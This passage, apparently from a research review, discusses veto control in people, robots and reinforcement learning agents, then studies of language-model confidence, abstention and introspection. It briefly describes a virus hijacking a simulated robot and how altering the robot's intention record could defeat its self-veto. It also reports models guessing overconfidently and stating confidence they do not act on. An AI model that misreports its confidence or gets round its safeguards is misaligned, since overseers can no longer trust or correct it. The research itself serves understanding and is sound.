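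Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, protected a simulated robot from hijacking by having it compare its actions with its intentions. A virus makes the robot attack a wounded comrade whenever it forms the intention to help. The robot reasons in a formal logic with a rule that an agent who acts while knowing the likely result intends the action. The first version cannot recognise a forced action, so it concludes that it intended both to help and to harm, and its reasoning reaches a contradiction. A second version can check whether an action came from its own intention. It observes the attack, finds no matching intention and shuts itself down. This veto depends on an accurate record of the robot's intentions, so a virus that also altered the record could defeat it.

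### Dropping a plan halfway

An agent may have reason to abandon a multi-step action before completing it. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, handles this by comparing values. In *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) called multi-step actions "options". An option specifies the situations in which it can start, how to choose each step and when to end. For the travel program, rebooking a trip could be one option and asking the traveller for new instructions another.

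Let Q(s, o) be the total reward the agent can expect if it continues option o from situation s and then goes on choosing options in its usual way. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it ends the option now and chooses again in its usual way. The agent drops the option when

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Suppose the travel program is halfway through booking a route with two changes when a seat on a direct flight becomes available. If continuing is worth 4 and choosing again is worth 6, dropping the current option raises the expected return from that point by 2.

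If the values are right, this rule cannot lower the expected return. An agent that may drop an option once behaves the same as one that always finishes its options unless and until the rule applies, so they expect the same rewards up to that point. From there, the agent that drops its option can expect V, which is larger than the Q that the other agent can expect. The same comparison applies to everything after the first interruption, so allowing a second one cannot lower the expected return either. Repeating the argument covers an agent that drops an option every time the rule applies.

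The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular interruption may still turn out badly. It also fails if the values are wrong. If the direct flight is likely to sell out and choosing again is really worth only 3, the program loses 1 by dropping a plan worth 4. The values must also reflect what the agent has already done. If a program has cancelled two of its four flights, V must reflect that it holds only two reservations when it chooses again.

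To apply the rule, the agent needs a little information about itself. It has to keep track of which option it is carrying out, because Q depends on that option, and both values depend on how the agent will choose later. The rule works only between steps, so if a single step cancels a flight, the program has to compare the two values before taking that step.

### Vetoing a movement at the last moment

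In all these models, a designer has specified what triggers a stop. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people can stop a movement that their brains have already begun to prepare. In his experiments in the 1980s, participants flexed a wrist whenever they liked and noted when they first felt the urge. A slow change in the brain's electrical activity, called the readiness potential, began about 550 ms before the movement, but participants reported first feeling the urge only about 200 ms before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, and proposed that people can still consciously veto them in the remaining time.

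Some of Libet's participants said they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. Libet had no brain recordings of these vetoes, because muscle activity triggered the recording and a vetoed movement produced none. He therefore asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then veto the movement. The philosopher Metzinger recounts in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* that a large readiness potential built up, and participants then stopped 100 to 200 ms before the set time. But they knew from the start that they would not move, so they may never have fully intended to.

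Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard (2007) used brain imaging to compare key presses people carried out with presses they chose to cancel at the last moment. According to the review *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, an area in the upper middle part of the frontal cortex was more active when people cancelled. Metzinger notes that this area does not overlap with the known networks for stopping in response to an outside signal.

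Later experiments make the separation less clear. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, gave the same people a stop-signal task and a task in which they chose whether to hold back. The review reports that holding back by choice involved the pre-supplementary motor area, which Wiecki and Frank list among the areas active in response inhibition generally. Imaging, like a probe, also can't show whether the activity that accompanies a veto causes it.

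In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) used a "duel" between people and a computer to test how late a person can still cancel a movement. In the game, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, participants saw a green light and could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked after about two seconds. They earned points if they pressed before the light turned red. At first, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this phase to train a program to detect the readiness potential, and the program then turned the light red when it predicted a movement.

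People could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun, as long as the red light came at least 200 ms before the movement would have started. If it came later, they began to move but did not always complete the press. The start of the readiness potential therefore does not commit a person to moving.

The 200 ms limit may reflect how long the stop process takes, rather than a point at which the movement itself becomes unstoppable. If the stop process takes 200 ms, as in the example of the race model, a red light 150 ms before the movement comes 50 ms too late even if nothing irreversible has happened yet. A faster stop process would move the limit closer to the movement. *Probing for Intentions* cites an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett that put the limit at about 130 ms instead, and *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* says that it probably varies from trial to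 trial. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people could stop a movement that had partly begun, as long as the change in the force of their fingers on a sensor had not passed a threshold.

The duel measured how late people can stop their own movement in response to a red light, so it did not test whether they can start the veto themselves. The choice also had little at stake. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones. The results may therefore not apply to someone deciding whether to send an angry email.

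### What causes a veto?

If unconscious brain activity starts a movement, it might also start the veto. Libet replied that a veto is a control function, different from becoming aware of an urge, and so might not need unconscious preparation. He added that no experiment had ruled out this possibility. Metzinger answers that the experience of vetoing depends on a physical event in the brain, and every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. He also points out that feeling oneself veto an action does not prove that one can veto it.

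Filevich and colleagues looked for earlier causes of decisions to inhibit. On some trials, participants could choose between pressing a key quickly and briefly holding back. Electrical activity at the top of the head during the 150 ms before the signal for this choice predicted whether they would hold back. This counts against Libet's suggestion that a veto may arise without preparation, although the prediction is statistical and does not show that the earlier activity determined each decision.

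Every veto in a computer program has earlier causes, but it can still be useful, just as determinism leaves the choices intact in McCarthy's example of the three machines. Its usefulness depends on what causes it. Unlike a program that stops at random, one that holds back because it has detected a missing seat check can adapt to different cases.

Another objection is to the idea that a person who cancels an action is fighting their own brain. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues compare a late veto to taking a domino out of a row that is already falling. Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, argues that this comparison places the person outside the brain, like someone standing beside the dominoes. In Reimer's example, someone about to throw a banana peel into a bin notices that the bin has no bag. On Reimer's account, this person stops intending to throw the peel and intends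 to keep still instead. If the hand lets go anyway, the signals for the old intention have reached the muscles before those for the new one could stop them. Reimer accepts that go and stop signals compete in the brain, but denies that the person is on one side of the competition.

An engineer can build an agent in which one component acts on another, as in the robot with supervisory attention, or one that drops an option and chooses again, which requires no separate component to oppose the first choice. The two could look the same to an observer.

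*Grin and bear it!* points out that people often hold back because they know they would regret an action later. *Modeling intentional inhibition of actions* (2015) presents a computational model from VU Amsterdam that builds on this kind of prediction. In the model, stronger preparation makes an action more likely, while a prediction of harm makes it less likely. The stop signal comes from inside the agent. With the angry email, the wish to tell the boss off would strengthen the preparation to click "Send", and the expected consequences would strengthen the stop signal. Separate kinds of desire influence the preparation and the inhibition. The model also represents whether the agent is aware of the action and regards it as its own.

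The model simulated five scenarios with the same parameter values. In one, the agent stopped an action even though its predicted effect was satisfactory, and in another it could not. Two others varied the prediction of impact and removed one kind of desire. In the remaining scenario, the agent selected and inhibited actions without awareness. The simulations show that one mechanism can produce all these patterns, but not that people use it. The scenario without awareness is still relevant to Libet's proposal because it separates inhibition that starts inside an agent from conscious inhibition.

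### Knowing that one can stop

Metzinger uses "veto autonomy" to mean the ability to voluntarily suspend or inhibit an action. He attributes it to the whole person, not to a part of the brain, and applies it to mental actions as well as movements. In *The myth of cognitive agency* (2013), he argues that people lack veto autonomy while their minds wander. He writes that someone lost in a daydream cannot actively stop it and has no explicit knowledge of the capacity to stop.

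Metzinger concludes that people lack control over their thoughts for about two thirds of their conscious lives, but his own calculation gives about half. He assumes that people's minds wander for 40% of a 16-hour waking day, or 384 minutes. Adding 247 minutes of dreams and other thoughts during sleep gives 631 of 1,207 conscious minutes. He calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out illness and intoxication, among other things.

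Daydreamers can usually stop as soon as they notice that they are daydreaming, so the claim that they lack the ability itself is hard to defend. Metzinger (2015), in *M-Autonomy*, takes the more moderate position that a daydreamer keeps the ability but temporarily loses the conscious knowledge of having it. He adds that people can use an ability deliberately only if their conscious self-model represents it. If so, a daydreamer cannot decide to use the ability, and the return of control must usually begin with an unconscious event.

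Metzinger thinks that a machine could in principle have this kind of autonomy too. It is easy to write a program that has an ability without knowing about it, and McCarthy draws a similar distinction between having choices and knowing about them. Suppose the travel program includes a command that halts a rebooking, but the command is missing from the list it chooses from. Another program could use the command to halt the rebooking, but the travel program could not choose to do so itself.

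Metzinger's *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* holds that a person who controls a robot through thought is responsible for its action only if he could have stopped it at the time. The principle does not cover robots that act alone. Ori Cohen, Doron Friedman and colleagues had already built a thought-controlled system, in which people in a brain scanner in Israel steered a humanoid robot in France by imagining movements. In Metzinger's thought experiment, the person in the scanner sees his ex-wife's new husband through the robot's eyes and has a violent fantasy, and the robot kills the man before the person can suppress it. Stopping the action could mean suppressing the fantasy or using some physical means, such as an emergency button.

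A brain-computer interface can remove the time a person needs to veto an action. Imagining a blow normally leads to nothing unless the person then prepares and carries out a movement, but with such an interface, imagining the blow can itself be the command. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* similarly warns that using the readiness potential to trigger actions early makes the machine respond faster but removes the person's chance to reconsider, and it advises against this method for critical actions.

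People can also lose the ability to stop an action even when they know they want to stop it. In anarchic hand syndrome, one hand performs purposeful actions against its owner's will. Metzinger describes a patient whose left hand unbuttons her gown just after her right hand has buttoned it, and sometimes tries to choke her at night. The syndrome generally involves damage to the pre-supplementary motor area on one side of the brain. Metzinger quotes Simone Kühn and colleagues, who observe that these patients appear to still intend to inhibit the hand's actions but cannot do so.

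The patient knows what she wants to stop but cannot stop it by intention alone, so she has to hold back her left hand with her right. Her monitoring works but is disconnected from control, as in the "spylike" mechanism that Nelson and Narens describe. Daydreamers have the opposite problem on Metzinger's later account, because they could stop but do not currently know that they can.

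## Do language models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer?

A language model can decline to answer a question when it is unsure, so question answering is a simple setting for testing whether monitoring affects control. Researchers can measure a model's confidence, let it abstain, and check whether it abstains more often when its confidence is low. A model that abstains mostly on questions it would get wrong may not be using its confidence. It may have learned that questions about obscure prizewinners are hard, and so decline all of them. An observer with no access to the model's internal states could do the same.

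### Measuring confidence

Confidence here means a model's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option, and researchers can use the probability of the chosen option as a measure of confidence. They can also ask the model how sure it is, and this self-report, given as a number or phrase, is called verbal confidence. The two measures can disagree. For example, a model may give option 2 a probability of 95% and then write that it is 60% sure. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that early models mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and were badly overconfident.

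Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Discrimination is a separate property, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

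Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A is 60% confident in every answer. Model B is 99% confident in its six right answers and 90% confident in its four wrong ones.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90 ≈ 0.37 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to skip. Model B could skip every question it would get wrong, but only with a threshold between 90% and 99%. If told to abstain below 75%, it would answer all ten questions. A model therefore needs discrimination to choose which questions to skip, and it also needs calibration if it is given a threshold to follow.

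Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. A model computes its probabilities from scores, and temperature scaling divides these scores by a constant chosen to minimise the ECE on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, the best constant in the experiment below was 4.1. If the scores of two options differ by 4.1, scaling lowers the probability of the higher-scoring one from 98% to 73%. The new probabilities contain no additional information about which answers are right.

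### Giving GPT-4o the option to abstain

The most detailed test is a four-phase experiment from Google DeepMind, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and no way to abstain, and got 63.7% right. After temperature scaling, its confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.90. Because GPT-4o could not abstain in this phase, this confidence could not be a by-product of deciding to abstain.

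The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the confidence c measured in the first phase. With its slope of 4.87 and its indifference point of about 0.77, the curve is

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(4.87(c − 0.77)))

| Confidence | Probability of abstaining |
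|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.77 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 1.0 | 25% |

The predicted rate of abstention falls gradually as confidence rises, and is still a quarter at full confidence. Confidence therefore influenced the decision to answer but did not fully determine it.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o might be responding to features of the questions rather than to its own confidence. They measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs with the options rearranged. They then measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and summarised its topic and wording. In a statistical model with all these predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. This is good evidence that GPT-4o wasn't merely recognising difficult topics.

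However, abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If the AUROC of 0.90 also held for these 1,000 questions, GPT-4o could have reached at least 80% by keeping only its 434 most confident original answers. It fell short partly because it answered every question afresh, and its top choice among the four original options changed in 18% of cases. The instructions may also have contributed. They stated that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one, so choosing the fifth option could mean "none of these is right" as well as "I am not sure".

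### Steering a model towards answering

A correlation cannot show that confidence causes abstention, so the third phase used steering. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They chose two sets of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. In one set, its best answer was far more probable than abstaining, and in the other, the margin was small. The steering vector was the difference between Gemma's average activations on the two sets.

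Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Adding the vector at full strength lowered the rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. In a statistical analysis, a shift in probability between abstaining and the real answers accounted for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a choice accounted for another 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that confidence drives abstention.

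The steering changed how often Gemma abstained, but perhaps not by changing how confident it was. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option was more probable than each of the other four. The probability shift that accounts for 67.1% of the effect is a change in the gap between option 5 and the others, and almost anything that altered Gemma's choice would have changed that gap. The steering vector also came from differences in this gap, so it could represent a preference for answering over choosing option 5, without any estimate of correctness. A vector built from the first phase, which had no fifth option, would be a better test. The researchers used the second phase because steering vectors normally come from the setting in which they will be used.

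Gemma's abstentions also predicted its errors poorly. As steering raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Its calibrated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of just 0.62, so even a model that closely followed its confidence when deciding whether to answer would have made many mistakes.

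The link between confidence and abstention looks stronger in simpler tasks. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, had four models, including one reasoning model, make visual judgements such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers varied how strongly each picture favoured one answer to test whether the gap between a model's scores for the two answers reflected noisy evidence. If it did, stronger evidence should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones, because a model would get an easy picture wrong only by a narrow margin. The scores showed this pattern in three tasks. When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, and accuracy on the rest came close to 100%. In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but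 the full pattern disappeared.

### Following a stated threshold

People who use a model may want it to be more careful with some questions than with others. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that makes this precise. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

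p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p exceeds the threshold τ. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85.

In the fourth phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold T, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold influenced its choices about as much as its confidence from the first phase did. But it did not apply the rule as stated. With confidence c in percent, the fitted model has it equally likely to answer or abstain when

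T = 1.80c − 97.6

At 80% confidence, the formula predicts that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is about 46%, but that point should be at 80%. At a threshold of zero, GPT-4o should never abstain, yet the formula predicts that it abstains half the time when its confidence is 54%. GPT-4o used its confidence and took the instruction into account, but it was much too cautious.

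The other models weighted confidence differently, with coefficients of 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek's model and 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma hardly abstained under the original instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with favourable wording, which may differ from what it usually does.

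The wording of a prompt can affect abstention far more than the confidence threshold does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the abstention rate alone would make these models look more careful than they were.

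Moon then tested the models without requiring them to monitor their own confidence. Moon gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Since they failed to apply the threshold even when given the probability, better monitoring alone would not have fixed their behaviour.

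Larger and newer models, including reasoning models, have a similar problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Answering then improves the expected score only if confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, models such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

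The researchers also applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence after the fact. This raised the DeepSeek reasoning model's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.61 to −0.03. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model had not acted on. But the model was still so overconfident that never answering, which scores zero, would have done slightly better.

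Training and testing may encourage this behaviour. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such scoring rewards unwarranted guesses, and propose instead that the question state how confident a model should be before it answers. According to Moon's summary of their test, four leading models abstained more as this threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them scored worse than if they had always abstained.

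These results limit what we can infer from GPT-4o, which is an old model by late 2026 and had to choose among a few options without writing out any reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether a model controls itself in the same way when its uncertainty builds up over a long chain of steps. Their findings show that some models can use confidence to abstain, but the work on penalties shows that more recent ones often don't.

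### Where verbal confidence comes from

Abstention seems to depend on more than how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. Kumaran and colleagues showed each of their four models its own earlier answers and asked it to rate them from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they improved predictions of abstention in all four models, even after allowing for calibrated confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

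Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than the probabilities of the options. In Gemma, probes on activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in verbal confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. The researchers infer that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal state, although probes alone cannot show that Gemma uses this state when it abstains.

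*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same group, examined whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for a rating, or does so automatically as it answers and stores the result. The study looked at the line break immediately after Gemma's answer. A transformer can use only earlier text at each position, so at the line break Gemma has no information that a request for a rating will follow.

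The researchers replaced the activations at this position with activations from a different question. Gemma's rating rose if it had been confident about the other question and fell if it had been unsure. Using a shorter set of instructions, they then blocked attention between positions. Blocking attention from the position that produces the rating to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. Gemma had apparently evaluated its answer before it was asked for a rating, and then retrieved the result.

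This evaluation contained information beyond how probable the words of the answer were. A set of measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Most of the findings also held in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Disabling the line break had less effect there because the model also stored information about its confidence throughout its written reasoning.

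In these models, then, an internal state formed before the request helps cause the rating, so the rating is not pure confabulation, though it can still be inaccurate. The evaluation at the line break comes after the answer, so it could help a model withdraw that answer, but a decision to abstain has to depend on something earlier.

Other models make less use of what their activations contain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases in which verbal confidence was close to chance at identifying errors, while probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate their effort and ability as well as their confidence after each of 38 tasks, and found that effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The researchers take no position on whether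 these ratings involve self-monitoring, and a model could rate its effort highly just because a task looks hard.

### Games that test confidence through choices

When a model rates its own confidence, it may be imitating what people write about being sure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids such ratings by adapting experiments on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can skip a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can use its own confidence should delegate the questions it is unsure about.

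Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could compare their choices with their earlier results. After he controlled for superficial cues such as each question's topic and length, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it did not exceed 0.3 in any of 17 models. When he instead used the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities to measure uncertainty, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Newer models generally did better.

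Superficial cues often predicted the choices as well as uncertainty did, and models responded to many of these cues in ways that didn't match their accuracy. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they had been better than average at those. Claude Sonnet 3.5's team was the only one that ever scored higher than either member would have alone. It did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points. Models seemed to do worse when they reasoned first, but this result is hard to interpret because after reasoning they were nearly certain of almost every answer, so their uncertainty varied little.

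In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. Ackerman tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks it to choose a different one. To do this reliably, the model must work out what it would say and then hold that back, so the game tests inhibition as well as self-knowledge. In a control condition, Ackerman tells the model that its response was "lost in transmission" and asks it to choose again.

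Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control condition, but the best achieved only about half the possible increase. Some could have done this without predicting their own answer, by choosing an implausible option or making their choices more random. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results that these strategies did not explain on both multiple-choice question sets. These three models did not stand out in the same way in the Delegate Game, so knowing whether one can answer may be a separate ability from knowing what one would answer.

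Cacioli's battery, in which models keep or withdraw answers they have already given, included versions of Qwen 80B with and without extended reasoning. The ordinary version's withdrawal rate was 29.5 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.5 points, because it kept nearly all its answers. DeepSeek R1, the model that withdrew nearly all its answers, also reasons at length, so reasoning did not make either model more selective about which answers it withdrew.

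The most accurate models in the battery were often the least selective. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal. These rankings call for some caution, because accurate models make so few mistakes that a handful of answers can determine their selectivity scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a difference of 93 points on the executive function tasks, where it got only two of 88 questions wrong. Without those tasks, its average over the main part of the battery falls from 39 points to 26.

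Cacioli also tested whether models asked for help before answering. A correct direct answer earned full credit, a correct answer with a hint earned half, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a failure to regulate their behaviour in advance. Under these rules, however, a direct answer is the best choice whenever it is more than 50% likely to be correct, so a model that expects to get most questions right should seldom ask for a hint.

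### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. Before training, the models' stated estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, a probe on their activations reached 0.73 on new topics. Some of the difference is due to the switch from stated estimates to a probe.

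The researchers then examined what the models had learned. They compared the estimates with accuracy, meaning the probability that the model gave to the right option, and with output consistency, which measures how far the model concentrated its probability on one option. For M options and an answer distribution with entropy H (a measure of how spread out it is),

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. An estimate that follows consistency will be high even though the answer is almost certainly wrong.

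The trained estimates followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training material, and consistency more closely on less similar ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, estimates on new arithmetic questions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Similarly, when models had learned to predict their accuracy in arithmetic, their estimates on science or medicine questions followed consistency instead.

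Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge because the model has learned how well it does on certain kinds of question, as an observer could from its past results. This ability relies on a superficial cue, how closely a question resembles earlier ones, and it did not carry over to unfamiliar subjects. The researchers call tracking consistency first-person metacognition because it uses a property of the model's own current state. Consistency tracking emerged early in training and worked across subjects. It also persisted when they moved the probe to the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared, so the probe was not simply copying the final output.

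Consistency is a less superficial signal, but it cannot reveal a false belief that the model holds firmly. The researchers suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model, because a firm false belief and a firm true one can produce the same internal signal. They tested only small models that answered without reasoning, so their results do not show how much checking its work would help a larger model.

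The training also gave the models a form of monitoring, but no way to use it to control whether they answered. The weights that the researchers added to produce the estimate left the network unable to answer questions, so it had to predict and answer in separate runs. Someone would have to add a step outside the model to make it abstain when the estimate was low.

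## How can a self-report be tested against the state it describes?

Suppose a traveller asks the travel program why it cancelled a flight before finding another seat, and it replies, "I was confident that the next departure had room." The reply may be true or a confabulation. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that language models learn from text that includes people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to sound introspective without examining its own states.

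People also give confident explanations that are false. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

### Four criteria for introspection

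Introspection means producing a self-report from the internal state itself, rather than from earlier outputs or general knowledge. Lindsey sets four criteria for it.

The self-report must be accurate. It fails this criterion if it credits the model with knowledge the model lacks, or if it describes adding two numbers by carrying the one when the model's layers used another method.

A self-report must be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and can write it without inspecting its own architecture.

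The internality criterion requires the state to influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If the travel program rereads its transcript, sees that it cancelled without searching, and writes "I was in a hurry", it has only inferred this from the transcript, as any reader could.

Finally, the report must come from a metacognitive representation, which represents the fact that the model is in that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model registered nothing about its own state before it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because a tendency to write "love" does not by itself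 produce the answer "yes". When asked this way, the best models detected and named an inserted concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey treats such answers as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but did not identify one inside the models.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

The privileged access test checks whether a model predicts itself better than another model can from the same evidence, as it should if it has access to its own states. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about what they would do, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one, and tested both on kinds of prompt not used in training. The models could not write out reasoning before predicting.

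| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More evidence did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%, after 10,000 examples.

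The models could also partly predict the probabilities of answers they were less likely to give. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. Training had shown the models only their most likely answers, but on a task of this kind, Llama's average error in predicting such probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it was trained on its own answers. GPT-4o and Llama improved much less when each was trained on the other's answers.

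In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without describing the new behaviour to it. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write, since a story is too long to compute before writing the first word. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%). By simulating itself, the travel program could predict that it would cancel first, but it could not explain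 why.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English and computed a second preference, M, from its answer. If a model introspects, its M should correlate more strongly with its own first preference, D, than with the D of any other model, even a nearly identical one. Their 21 open models included copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

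The correlations between M and D never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Similar models predicted each other better than dissimilar ones did, but after allowing for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same when the models had to choose the next word of a text, including texts made of random words, where there was no right answer for them to agree on.

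The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found that before special training, most models predicted their own behavior no better than always guessing the most common answer would, and Song and colleagues used no such training. GPT-4o and Llama are also very different models, so some of the advantage Binder and colleagues found might disappear if the outsider were a near copy of the model it predicted.

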